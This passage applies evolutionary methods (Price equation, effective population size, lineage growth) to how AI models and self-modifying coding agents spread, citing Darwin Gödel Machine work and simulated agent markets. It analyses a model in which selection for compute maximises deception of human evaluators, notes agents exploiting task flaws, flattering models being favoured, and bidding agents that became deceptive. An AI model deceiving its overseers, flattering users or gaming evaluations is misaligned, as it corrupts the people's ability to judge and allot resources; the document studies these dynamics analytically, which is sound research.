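One of Harris's examples shows how a program can be fitter than its ancestor and still be heading for extinction. The first program has a fitness of 1 and produces two designs equally often, with fitnesses of 1.5 and 0.5. In the next generation, fitness goes up or down by 0.25, then by 0.125 in the one after, and so on. The best line's fitness approaches 2 without reaching it, and the first program's lineage exponent is 2. A grandchild produced by an increase and then a decrease has a fitness of 1.25, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, and its exponent is 1.5. Its descendants become more numerous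 every generation, but their share of the population eventually falls to nothing because the best line grows faster.

A descendant's exponent can't be higher than its ancestor's, because the descendant's lineage is part of the ancestor's. So when every program has an exponent, evolution gradually eliminates the branches whose exponents have fallen below the first program's.

### When fitness falls, and what stops it

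Nothing so far guarantees that fitness will rise. If each program proposes a single successor and each successor is worse than the last, fitness falls indefinitely because there are no better designs to select. In biology, average fitness cannot fall under constant selection if there is no mutation, a result R. A. Fisher published in 1930. With mutation, a type that starts with much higher fitness can still lose if most of its offspring are defective. Suppose type A has a fitness of 3 but only 30% of its offspring work, while type B has a fitness of 1.2 and 95% of its offspring work. The size of A's line is multiplied by 0.9 each generation, while B's is multiplied by 1.14.

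Harris first considers a mild safeguard, in which at least a fraction $\eta$ of each program's proposed successors are as fit as the program itself. This keeps long-run growth at or above $\eta f^*$, where $f^*$ is the upper limit of the fitness values the process can reach. The guarantee can be very weak. With $\eta$ = 0.1 and $f^*$ = 5, it allows the population to halve every generation.

The stronger safeguard is locking, which prevents a good design from being lost once evolution has found it. Every program has a probability of at least $\eta$ of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever copies itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to that limit, and nearly all of the population ends up close to it. Suppose the best design so far has a fitness of 3. Its locked copies triple every generation, so slower-growing lines become a negligible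 share of the population. When a design with a fitness of 3.5 appears, its locked copies outgrow those with a fitness of 3 in the same way.

The upper limit also matters because, without it, a new design can be so fit that its offspring vastly outnumber all the earlier locked copies, and most of those offspring may be failures. This can happen repeatedly, each time leaving a fraction of nearly $1-\eta$ of the population with a fitness of zero.

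A locked copy in this sense has to keep receiving compute at its original rate, so saving a model's weights isn't enough to lock it. Harris also gives each program a fixed fitness, but a real model's share of compute can fall when a better or cheaper model comes out, as GPT-5.6 Luna's probably did when GPT-6 Luna was released. Real models are therefore unlikely to satisfy the condition for long.

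If locking and an upper limit hold, they preserve any trait that brings a program more compute, including deception. In Harris's model, fitness is the sum of a contribution from real capability and one from deceiving the people who allot compute, and the two traits vary independently. Evolution then maximises both. For example, if capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 2, the population approaches a fitness of 8. Programs that are fully capable but honest stay at 6, so they decline each generation relative to equally capable programs that also deceive.

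This result holds only if deception brings programs more compute. If evaluators caught deceptive programs and cut their compute, the second contribution would be negative and selection would remove the trait. Harris suggests allotting compute by objective criteria, such as results on a well-defined task. Programs might still evolve to exploit flaws in the task, but they would gain nothing from deceiving people. The compute a program receives shows only the sum of the two contributions, so separating them requires a test of usefulness that doesn't affect which programs get compute.

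Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Programs don't communicate, form coalitions or respond to what humans do, and humans don't respond to them. The tree also rules out merging two designs or reusing parts of an old one, which developers of real models do routinely. The exponent may not exist, for instance if average fitness alternates between 1 and 2 and stays at each value for longer and longer. Two lineages can also both have an exponent of 1 even though one stays constant in size and the other slowly shrinks, reaching 1% of its original size after 100 generations.

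### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Following descendants requires a record of them, and on the Hugging Face Hub that record rarely goes back even three generations. Systems in which agents rewrite their own code are much better for this, because they create every descendant automatically and can record all of them.

Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* describes a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with tests. The system starts with one coding agent, made of a frozen language model and the software around it. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The parent examines its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to produce a child. The child enters the archive if it runs and can still edit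 code.

The system picks parents by much the same rule as the mathematical agents described earlier. It favours agents that have high scores on a coding benchmark and few working children, though every agent in the archive has some chance of being picked. The rule affects how many children an agent has, but not how good those children will be.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on a sample of 50 tasks, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Chance probably explains part of the gap, because a score of 38% on 50 tasks has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and the highest scorer among dozens of agents tends to have been lucky.

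Two ancestors of the SWE-bench winner, created in rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. Anyone ranking agents by benchmark score alone would have underrated both. Agent 24 became the starting point for a large group of later improvements.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version without the archive, in which the latest working agent was always the next parent. It did worse because one bad change made every later improvement harder. That version resembles Harris's single line of successors, where nothing prevents decline. The archive protects against decline in part as locking does, since a parent remains available however bad its children are.

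The code changes that the winning agent inherited also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched the language model it ran on, but the size of the benefit depended heavily on the model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% and the winning agent 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23% and 33%.

This is still a record of realised fitness. Agent 24 may have been an exceptionally good ancestor, or its children may have done well by chance. To estimate its expected fitness, researchers would have to restart the search many times from agent 24 and from another agent with the same score, and compare the descendants. This would be slow, because a single run on SWE-bench takes about two weeks.

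### Scoring an agent by its descendants

Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a better coding score is better at improving itself, because rewriting its own software is a coding task. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption and found that the connection is weak. They call an agent's potential for self-improvement its metaproductivity, and they call the gap between that potential and the agent's own score the "Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch".

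Their measure of this potential is the expected score of the best agent that an agent's lineage will contain when the search ends. Here $C(a)$ is the lineage of agent $a$, including $a$ itself, and $U$ is an agent's score:

$$\mathrm{CMP}(a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{a' \in C(a)} U(a')\Bigr]$$

Because the search hasn't ended, the system estimates this by dividing the number of tests the whole lineage has passed so far by the number it has taken. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30, and its three children pass 12, 15 and 18. Agent B passes 24, and its three children pass 30, 33 and 36. A has the better score, 50% against 40%. But A's lineage has passed 75 of 240 tests, or 31%, while B's has passed 123, or 51%, so B is the more promising parent.

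The system then draws a plausible success rate at random for each lineage, given its passes and failures, and expands the agent whose lineage has the highest draw. Draws vary widely for lineages with few results, so these lineages are sometimes chosen. Testing is a separate step from expansion, so the system can switch to a better candidate if a new agent fails its first nine tests, whereas an earlier system might run dozens of tests on that agent.

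Across the two benchmarks, the lineage estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with metaproductivity. The score-based guides that two earlier systems used had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. An agent's own score therefore accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation in metaproductivity, compared with 40% to 61% for the lineage estimate. Some advantage is expected because the lineage estimate already uses descendants' results. Still, the comparison means that an analyst who has even a few results from descendants should use them.

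Choosing parents this way also improved the search modestly. The best agent scored 56.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% and 50% for the two earlier systems, and the search took less than half the computing time. If those scores come from 60 tasks, the lead over the next-best system is only two tasks, so the reduction in computing time is the more convincing result.

Wang and colleagues measure the quality of an agent's descendants, while Harris's exponent measures their quantity. A lineage with one excellent agent and many that leave no descendants would do well on Wang's measure and possibly badly on Harris's. Quality and quantity are linked inside these systems, because agents or lineages with good results get more chances to reproduce. Nobody has shown that the same link holds for models on the market.

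This method suits other self-improving agents less well. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Early descendants may then be a worse guide to later ones, because the way the agents produce children keeps changing. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working. If it leaves no separate child, evaluators can track how that one agent changes, but they have no lineage to score.

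### Benchmark scores and architecture changes

Biologists call the range of effects that new mutations have on fitness, from lethal to beneficial, the distribution of fitness effects. Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, applied the idea to the designs of neural networks. He collected 935 ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or change one component of a model and measure its performance again, from 161 publications. He defined the fitness effect as

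$$\Delta = \frac{\text{changed performance} - \text{original performance}}{|\text{original performance}|}$$

Of the 568 experiments that removed a whole component, 68% made the model worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. Of the smaller changes, such as adjusting a setting, 51% made the model worse. Spiro reports that the distribution of effects is similar in shape to those of fruit flies and yeast, while the proportions are closest to those of two viruses. He concludes that the statistical structure of evolution doesn't depend on whether the changes are blind or deliberate.

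The biological side of this comparison is weak. For most organisms, Spiro had access only to published summaries, so he generated artificial data from them and compared the AI results with those data. He also acknowledges that removing parts from any modular system, such as a large piece of software, might give a similar distribution.

The finding that 13% of removals were beneficial is also doubtful. Spiro says the figure is higher than the 1% to 6% in biology because researchers test changes they believe might help. But researchers often remove a component to show that it was needed, and then they expect the model to get worse.

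The 13% figure also depends on how Spiro collected the data. None of the 140 experiments he gathered by hand showed a benefit, compared with 15.3% of the 795 that a language model extracted. He explains that the hand-collected set contained only removals, while the extracted set also included substitutions that improved performance. But the 13% figure covers only removals. If its 568 experiments include all 140 collected by hand, the other 428 must contain all of the roughly 74 beneficial cases, a rate of 17% that substitutions can't explain. One possible explanation to check is that the extraction treated increases in measures such as error rate as improvements.

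The size of an effect also depends on the choice of measure. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 81%, the effect is −0.10 relative to its starting value. The same change raises the error rate from 10% to 19%, which gives an effect of −0.90 once the sign is reversed so that negative values still mean worse performance. Combining many kinds of measure therefore makes the shape of the distribution hard to interpret.

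The larger problem for our purposes is that Spiro's data describe how removing a component affects what a model can do, and estimating how far the design would spread takes an additional step. In biology, a fitness effect is a change in how well an organism reproduces. Most ablated models appear only in a paper's results table, and nobody deploys them or builds on them.

That step can reverse the sign of the effect. Suppose removing a component lowers performance by 2% and halves the compute needed for each answer. Spiro's formula gives an effect of −0.02. But a provider with a fixed amount of hardware could run twice as many copies, and if customers accepted the slightly worse answers, fitness measured by the number of running copies would double. In the GPT-5.6 sale, Luna's traffic also multiplied with no change to its weights.

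Spiro also catalogued 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024, with their parents and key components, which could support a direct test for architectures. One could count how many later architectures kept each component in the ablation data, and check whether the components whose removal did the most damage were kept most often. For models on the market, the equivalent test would take all the models on a routing service in one month and check whether, among models with similar prices, benchmark scores predict growth in share over the next several months. If they don't, benchmark scores measure quality and shouldn't be used as a measure of fitness.

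## Counting generations, lineages and population size

To convert growth per generation into growth per month, we need to know how long a generation lasts. A lineage that doubles every generation grows 4,096-fold in a year if a generation takes a month, but only twofold if it takes a year. The number of separate lineages that remain also matters. So does the size of the population, because chance has more influence in a small one. Biologists have standard methods for measuring all of these, but each needs some care with AI models.

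### Generation time

Generation time is the average age of a parent when its offspring appear, counting the parent once for each offspring. If a model has $b(a)$ offspring at age $a$, its generation time is

$$T = \frac{\sum_a a\,b(a)}{\sum_a b(a)}$$

Suppose a model gains 100 derivatives one month after its release, 50 at three months and 10 at twelve months. Then

$$T = \frac{100 \times 1 + 50 \times 3 + 10 \times 12}{160} \approx 2.3 \text{ months}$$

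A plain average of the three ages would be 5.3 months, because it gives the last ten derivatives as much weight as the first hundred.

A young model's generation time looks too short because its late offspring don't exist yet. Three months after release, the same model would have a generation time of only 1.7 months. To correct for this, researchers can follow models released in the same month until new derivatives have nearly stopped appearing, which can take a while. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on the Hugging Face Hub grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. A measurement taken during the fast growth would miss many of the derivatives that models produce when they are older.

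The Hub lists an upload date for each model, so an analyst can subtract the parent's date from the child's for every recorded link. The analyst should exclude parents with the Hub's placeholder date of March 2, 2022, because a 2020 model fine-tuned in June 2022 would look three months old at the time.

A lineage with shorter generations can outgrow one whose models each leave more offspring. If each model leaves $R$ offspring, all at age $T$ months, the lineage's log growth per month is $\ln R / T$. This rate is 0.55 for models that leave 3 offspring at age 2 months, and 0.19 for models that leave 10 at age 12 months. Starting from one model each, after a year the first lineage has 729 members in its newest generation and the second has 10.

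This shortcut fails when a parent's offspring appear at very different ages. Suppose each model leaves two offspring at one month and two more at eleven months. It has four offspring and a generation time of six months, so the shortcut gives a log growth of 0.23 per month. But the first two offspring have children of their own a month later, and the lineage roughly doubles every month even without the late offspring. The exact rate is the value of $r$ that solves

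$$\sum_a b(a)\,e^{-ra} = 1$$

which here is 0.69, three times the shortcut's answer. When most offspring come early and a few come much later, as with many popular open-weight models, the analyst should solve this equation instead of dividing by the average age.

### Clocks for releases and agents

Release dates are the easiest dates to find for hosted models, but the interval between releases depends on which releases count. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months apart. If we also count GPT-4o, released in May 2024, the intervals are 14 and 15 months.

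| Type of offspring | Interval | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, then to GPT-6 | 29 months, then about 13 | Whole-number versions only |
| Meta's Llama 1 to Llama 4 | 5, 9 and 12 months | Whole-number versions only |
| Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, March 2024 to September 2025 | About 4 months | Six versions, including updates |
| Agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine | About 4 hours | Time between births, in a run of 80 rounds over two weeks |

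These release intervals equal generation times only if each version descends entirely from the one before. If a new Sonnet took half its inherited features from the previous version, then four months old, and half from the one before that, then eight months old, the generation time would be six months. The analyst should also measure from release to release, because developers may start training a successor before they release its parent, and measuring to the start of training could then give the parent a negative age.

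*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* defines an AI generation as one cycle of training and deployment. Lo and Zhao assume that a cycle lasts between three months and a year, so a human generation of 25 to 30 years contains 25 to 120 AI generations. This range is wide enough to change the model's predictions. In one example, people reward AI systems indiscriminately and shared failures are rare, so systems that spend 5% of their resources on serving people decline by about 5% per AI generation relative to those that only copy themselves. Over a human generation, the ratio of the first group to the second falls to 28% of its starting value if there are 25 AI generations, and to 0.2% if there are 120.

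Any quantity measured per generation depends on how long a generation lasts. If a three-month generation carries a 5% risk of a shared failure, a one-year generation carries a risk of about 19%. Lo and Zhao note that their upper limit on how much AI systems will serve people also depends on the length chosen for a generation.

Agents can run through generations much faster, but their generation time is easy to misjudge. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system of self-modifying coding agents described earlier, a new agent appeared about every four hours. However, its archive keeps old agents available as parents, so the generation time could be many times the interval between births. For example, if an agent created in round 4 has a child in round 24, the parent is 20 rounds old, or about 84 hours.

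Replacing agents does not necessarily produce a new generation. Suppose each of OpenAI's 10,000 mathematical agents had run for an hour before another replaced it. The population would have turned over 88 times in 88 hours, but if every replacement started with the same weights and the same prompt, there would have been no new generation of weights or prompts. The agents did share intermediate findings and build on promising ones, so a study of how ideas spread could treat a finding as the parent and measure the time until another agent extended it.

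Search within a generation also changes how many generations adaptation takes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* simulates a population after the best mix of two behaviours has shifted from 40:60 to 60:40, when only one individual in 10,000 has the new mix. Recovering 99% of the lost growth took about 145 generations with selection alone. It took 22 when individuals could also learn and pass on what they had learned, and 6.2 when they could also generate and test one variant of themselves per generation. If a generation lasts three months, these times are about 36 years, five and a half years, and a year and a half. If it lasts four hours, 6.2 generations take about one day.

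With ten variants per generation the population needed only 3.9 generations, but whether that saves time depends on how the agents test the variants. Suppose learning takes an hour per generation and each variant takes half an hour to test. If agents test all the variants at once, a generation lasts an hour and a half however many variants there are, and ten variants cut the total time from 9.3 hours to 5.9. If they test one after another, a generation with ten variants lasts six hours, and the total rises to 23.4 hours even though there are fewer generations.

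Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, puts the median time a model spends at the top of the index at about seven weeks. This measures how quickly one leader replaces another, which can differ from generation time because the new leader is often a competitor's model rather than a descendant of the old one. If three developers each released a new best model every 21 weeks, at evenly spaced times, the leader would change every seven weeks, but each developer's generation time would be 21 weeks. A single developer releasing a new best model every seven weeks would produce the same figure. A model can also have most of its offspring long after it has lost the lead.

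### Running copies and heritable variation

Because copying weights is exact, a million running copies of one model add no heritable variation in weights. A million bacteria do add variation, because copying errors occur as they divide and some pass to their descendants. A model with 100 copies and 50 developers fine-tuning it therefore produces more variation than one with a million copies and no fine-tunes.

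The same million copies might run under 5,000 different system prompts, which can evolve separately from the weights. The census population is the number of individuals, and what we count as an individual should therefore depend on the trait under study. We count distinct sets of weights for traits stored in the weights, and prompts in separate use for traits stored in prompts.

Chance can also have a large effect on a model's share even when there are many copies. Suppose two equally good models compete to fill a million running copies. If each copy were a separate random choice between them, each model's share would typically differ from 50% by about 0.05 percentage points. If 100 companies each chose one model at random for 10,000 copies, the typical difference would be 5 percentage points, the same as in a population of 100 copies, because there were only 100 independent choices.

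### Effective population size

To measure the effect of chance, biologists compare a real population with an idealised one called a Wright–Fisher population. Its size is constant, and each individual has a parent chosen at random from the whole previous generation. The effective population size is the size of the Wright–Fisher population in which chance would change frequencies as fast as it does in the real one.

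Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, adapted the idea to traits that people copy from one another. Their version suits AI models well, since each copy has one parent and a popular parent can have almost any number of copies. In a population of constant size $N$, where offspring number has variance $\sigma^2$,

$$N_e = \frac{N-1}{\sigma^2}$$

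If 10 of 1,000 models leave 100 offspring each and the other 990 leave none, the mean number of offspring is 1 and the mean of the squared numbers is 100. The variance is therefore 99, and the effective size is 999/99, or about 10. In a Wright–Fisher population of 1,000, the variance would be about 1 and the effective size about 1,000. Deffner and colleagues likewise find that the effective size is 10 when 10 randomly chosen individuals serve as role models for all 1,000 members of the next generation.

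AI populations usually grow, which makes the simple formula misleading. If the ten successful models leave 300 offspring each, the mean rises to 3 and the variance to 891, and the formula gives an effective size of about 1. Nothing has changed in how unequal the parents are, so the answer should still be about 10. With $\bar{k}$ as the mean number of offspring, Deffner and colleagues give a version that allows for growth:

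$$N_e = \frac{(N-1)\,\bar{k}^2}{\sigma^2}$$

This does give 10. It measures how far chance will move the shares of different types, and is called the variance effective size. A second version, the inbreeding effective size, measures how likely two offspring are to have the same parent:

$$N_e = \frac{N\bar{k}-1}{\bar{k}-1+\sigma^2/\bar{k}}$$

The inbreeding and variance effective sizes agree when the population is constant, but they can differ greatly when it grows. Suppose developers make 2,000 fine-tunes from two base models, choosing the base model for each at random. Any two fine-tunes have a 50% chance of sharing a base model, so the inbreeding size is 2. But each base model will have nearly half the fine-tunes, so the variance size is 2,000. The inbreeding size is the right one for estimating how many models might carry the same inherited flaw, and the variance size for estimating how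 much a model's share might change by chance.

The Hugging Face Hub's family trees can be used to calculate how often two fine-tunes share a parent. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links, which make about 18.3 billion possible pairs of fine-tunes. About 120 million of those pairs, or one in 152, share a parent. The rate would be the same if the fine-tunes were divided equally among 152 parents.

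This figure pools every year up to the snapshot, so it isn't the effective size for any one generation. If the fine-tunes were spread evenly over four years, and no parent had fine-tunes in more than one year, the effective number of parents per year would average about 38. Spam and successive stages of one training run could also distort the figure, since a single account that uploads hundreds of fine-tunes of the same model adds tens of thousands of sibling pairs.

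When a population's size varies, its smallest generations have the most influence on its effective size. Deffner and colleagues compare a stable population of 500 with one of 1,000 that fell to 10 individuals ten generations ago. The second has an effective size of only about 92, the harmonic mean of its sizes over the ten generations. With innovations appearing at a rate of 10% per individual, they expect 223 variants in the stable population and 41 in the other. If a platform wiped its users' agent prompts and everyone started again from ten backups, the effective size would stay low long after the number of prompts had recovered.

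Effective size can also exceed census size. *Evidence for positive selection on Mycobacterium tuberculosis within patients* models bacteria that all divide in two, after which half the daughter cells survive at random. A cell leaves zero, one or two surviving offspring with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The variance in offspring number is 1/2, so the effective size is twice the census size. A provider that doubled the running copies of every model and then shut down half of all copies at random would have the same effect. In practice, providers choose which copies to shut down according to their model, which makes the variance much larger.

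Effective population size also depends on who copies from whom. In simulations by Deffner and colleagues, it fell well below the census size when a few well-connected individuals served as role models for many others. It rose above the census size when people copied mostly from their neighbours, because then nobody could have very many followers. A public list of trending models probably pushes effective size down, whereas separate communities that each build on their own favourites would push it up. Different traits in the same population can also have different effective sizes. For example, a licence passes from parent to fine-tune, while a useful system prompt can spread through a single popular forum post.

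The effective size of 10 in the first example depends on treating the differences between models as luck. If the ten successful models succeeded because they were cheaper, they would probably succeed again next time, and the calculation would exaggerate the role of chance. We can't tell from the variance alone which explanation is true. The next section discusses this problem.

A large effective size also doesn't mean that a population is diverse. Deffner and colleagues simulated people who were disproportionately likely to copy common variants. Effective size dropped at first and then recovered almost to the census size, by which time nearly everyone had the same variant. Once everyone has the same variant, whom they copy no longer affects diversity. When people preferred rare variants, diversity was greater than under random copying, even though effective size was lower. An analyst who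 wants to know how much diversity remains has to measure it directly.

### Effective number of lineages

To count lineages, we choose a starting date, treat each individual alive on that date as a founder, and assign every later individual to the founder it descends from. Merges can split their credit in the proportions used for counting offspring. A plain count of surviving lineages gives too much weight to tiny ones, so it is better to use the effective number. If lineage $i$ has a share $p_i$ of the population, this is

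$$L = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective number of lineages is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each lineage's share of the population. That sum is the chance that two individuals picked at random belong to the same lineage. Ten equal lineages have an effective number of 10. If one lineage has 91% of the population and nine have 1% each, the effective number is 1.2.

The effective number of lineages depends on how models are grouped. In the OpenRouter figures given earlier for one week of late October 2026, the six leading models, which include both hosted and open-weight ones, have an effective number of 4.5 if each row is a separate lineage and 2.8 if the two DeepSeek rows are combined. Including the rest of the traffic would raise both numbers.

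The effective number can often be estimated without a full list of shares, because squaring makes small shares almost irrelevant. Anthropic received 64% of spending on Vercel's routing service in August. If each developer's models form one lineage, the effective number was between 1.9 and 2.4, depending on how Anthropic's rivals divided the other 36%. On OpenRouter in September, Anthropic and OpenAI had roughly equal shares of spending, at most about 37% each, and open-weight models had 26%. If each company had the full 37%, the effective number was between 2.9 and 3.7, depending on how many developers shared the open-weight portion.

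In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives of open-weight models on the Hub were based on Qwen and 11% on Llama. The effective number of families was therefore about 2, whether the other 20% came from one family or thousands. Over all years, Google, Meta and Qwen models accumulated between 29,000 and 33,000 fine-tunes each, so the effective number among those three companies was 2.99, almost the maximum of 3. These totals leave out adapters, which explains part of the difference, but they also include older fine-tunes of families that developers now use less. Monthly figures are therefore better for measuring current diversity.

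Model families with separate weights may also have connected designs, because distillation trains one model on another's outputs without copying its weights. Suppose four developers have equal shares and three of them trained their models mainly on the fourth's outputs. The effective number of families is 4 when counted by weights and 1 when counted by design. A flaw in the fourth model's answers could then appear in all four models.

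The effective number of lineages normally falls over time even if no model has any advantage. In a population of constant effective size $N_e$, where every individual starts as its own founder, the chance that two individuals share a founder after $t$ generations is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{N_e}\right)^t$$

and the effective number of lineages is roughly one divided by this. With an effective size of 1,000, it is about 200 after five generations and 50 after twenty. With an effective size of 10, it is 2.4 after five generations and 1.1 after twenty. In most of the market simulations where agents paid for each token, all 20 agents ended up descended from one founder. Given enough generations, chance alone would produce the same result, so the disappearance of the other lineages doesn't show that the winning founder was fitter.

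## Separating selection from chance, copying bias and design

A trait can become common without selection. Chance can leave a whole population descended from one founder, which makes that founder's traits common. Developers may also build a trait into new versions regardless of what the old ones were like, and people who modify a model may tend to change it in one direction. The trait's share can rise in all these cases, just as it can under selection, so an analyst can't identify the cause from that share alone. The analyst also needs to know which models descend from which and, ideally, to have a comparison population in which success has no effect on reproduction.

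### The Price equation

In 1970 the American scientist George Price published an equation that divides any change in a trait's average into two parts. Give each parent a trait value $z$ and a number of offspring $w$, and let $\Delta z$ be the average trait value of its offspring minus its own. Then

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

The left-hand term, selection, is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and zero when the trait and offspring number are unrelated. The right-hand term, transmission, is the average change in the trait from parents to their offspring, weighted by how many offspring each parent has.

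Suppose half the models in a population flatter their users and score 1 for flattery, while the rest score 0. The flatterers leave three offspring each and the others leave one. The average score is 0.5 and the average fitness is 2. The average of fitness times score, $w \times z$, is 1.5, so the covariance is 1.5 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.5. Dividing by the average fitness of 2 gives a selection term of 0.25. If offspring had the same scores as their parents, the average score would rise by 0.25 to 0.75.

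But suppose the flatterers' developers reduce the flattery in each new version, so that those offspring score 0.6 instead of 1. The transmission term is then 0.5 × 3 × (−0.4) / 2 = −0.30. Three quarters of the new models score 0.6 and the rest score 0, so the average falls by 0.05, to 0.45, even though flattering models left three times as many offspring as blunt ones. Anyone who saw only the two averages would conclude that flattery was a slight handicap. If the developers had reduced the score by less than one third, the average would have risen.

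The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Laufer and colleagues found that licences on the Hugging Face Hub changed in 15% of parent–child pairs, mostly towards more permissive ones. Suppose 60% of models have a restrictive licence and average 2.2 fine-tunes each, while the other 40% have a permissive licence and average 1.7. Selection then lowers the permissive share by 6 percentage points. If 15% of the restrictive models' children switch to a permissive licence, transmission raises that share by 9.9 points, for a net rise from 40% to about 44%. Permissive licences would be spreading because uploaders, or their software, change the label, even though restrictively licensed models have more children.

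Both terms assume that every new model has a parent in the data. A model that a company trains from scratch may have none, so newcomers need a separate term. If newcomers made up a fifth of the next generation in the flattery example and scored 0.9 on average, the overall average would be 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54. Flattery would have risen from 0.5 only because of the newcomers.

### Luck in the selection term

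The equation holds for any set of offspring counts because it only rearranges them, so its selection term includes luck. The number of offspring a model actually leaves is its realised fitness, which is its expected fitness plus a chance deviation. If the lucky models happen to share a trait, the selection term is positive even when the trait has no effect on fitness.

One way to check whether chance could explain a difference is to shuffle the labels. Suppose three models with a trait have 5, 4 and 3 fine-tunes, and three without it have 2, 1 and 0. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six models have the trait, and only the actual one gives the models with the trait such a large lead, so chance would produce this result one time in 20. With two models on each side, both models with the trait would have more fine-tunes than both without it one time in six by chance.

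The shuffle treats the six models as six separate cases. If one company released all three models with the trait, they also share its brand, prices and customers, so there is really only one comparison.

### A simulated market with a neutral control

Pilgrim and colleagues dealt with relatedness by treating each run of their simulated market as a single observation. Their experiment is a useful template because it includes a condition with no selection.

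In each run, 20 agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions for 25 rounds. The same model replaced bankrupt agents by rewriting prompts from the five most profitable agents. The agents differed only in their system prompts, which all descended from one two-sentence prompt. In each round, every agent received the same problem, which used five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, agents paid 500 units for each wrong answer and nothing for tokens. In the token market, they paid one unit for each output token and nothing for wrong answers.

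An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. Neither the agents nor the rewriting model had access to the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback, so they could not have learned what earned payment and adjusted their behaviour.

The neutral condition had no money. Each round, two random agents left, and rewritten copies of random agents took their places. Prompts still varied and passed from parent to child, but an agent's performance did not affect how often it was copied. Each condition had ten runs, using the same ten sets of questions.

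| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Population replacements over 25 rounds | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Founders with descendants at the end | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |
| Largest lineage's final share | 47% | 93% | 32% |

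Accuracy also rose by 29 percentage points in the neutral condition, where there was no selection, so the rise to 94% may not be due to selection alone. The neutral rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.117 after a correction for the paper's 12 tests, and 0.039 before it), but ten runs can easily miss a real effect, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they can't rule out a bias in the rewriting. A model that has to vary a two-sentence prompt will probably add to it, and the extra instructions may well ask the model answering the prompt to take care or show its working.

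It is therefore better to compare the final rounds with each other. Accuracy ended 27 points higher in the accuracy market than in the neutral condition, and 57 points lower in the token market. From the first round to the last, accuracy rose 57 points in the accuracy market and fell 27 points in the token market. So the fine for errors looks about twice as powerful as the token charge if we compare first and last rounds, but about half as powerful if we compare each market with the neutral condition.

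Pilgrim and colleagues could statistically attribute the two changes in accuracy and the fall in token use to selection. The fourth market change, a rise in token use in the accuracy market, was not clearly larger than the rise in the neutral condition.

The neutral condition is a better control for the token market than for the accuracy market. Over 25 rounds, total replacements equaled 2.5 times the 20-agent population in both the token market and the neutral condition, but only 0.9 times in the accuracy market. Prompts in the accuracy market were rewritten far fewer times, so any bias had less opportunity to build up. If the bias grows in proportion to the number of rewrites, it would explain about 11 of the 57 points gained in the accuracy market, rather than 29.

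New prompts probably account for only part of the large rise in accuracy, which took less than one full replacement of the population. The 20 founders already differed from one another, and removing the inaccurate ones raises the average without any further variation.

The payments explain why turnover was so uneven. In the accuracy market, an agent with accuracy $a$ gained $500a - 400$ units per round on average, so it broke even at 80%. At the initial accuracy of 37%, it lost 215 units a round and could expect to go bankrupt after about five rounds, while at 94% it gained 70. In the token market, an agent that used 309 tokens lost 209 units a round, and one that used 160 still lost 60. The average agent in the token market was losing money even in the last round, so bankruptcies continued and adaptation was probably incomplete when the runs stopped.

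Pilgrim and colleagues mention a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which cooperation between agents rose over ten generations with one language model and fell with another. The study had no neutral condition, so the change might have come from how each model rewrites strategies rather than from selection. In a study by Ying and colleagues, agents bidding for contracts rewrote their own instructions and became deceptive. No agent replaced any other, so this was a change within individuals. It would be part of the transmission term in the Price equation if the agents later had offspring that inherited the new instructions.

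### Correlated traits

Accuracy collapsed in the token market because it was tied to token use, even though nobody wanted wrong answers and no rule rewarded them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets long multiplications right far more often when it writes out the steps, which takes tokens. Agents that survived the token charge had prompts such as "You are a silent calculator", and they mostly gave wrong answers that used few tokens.

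The correlation between accuracy and token use was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents and 0.78 in the neutral condition, which shows that the link comes from the model itself rather than from selection.

The Price equation would give accuracy a negative selection term in the token market, which is correct but misleading. The philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes selection *of* a trait, which includes anything carried along with a successful trait, from selection *for* a trait that causes success. This market selected for brevity, and the selection of inaccuracy was a side effect.

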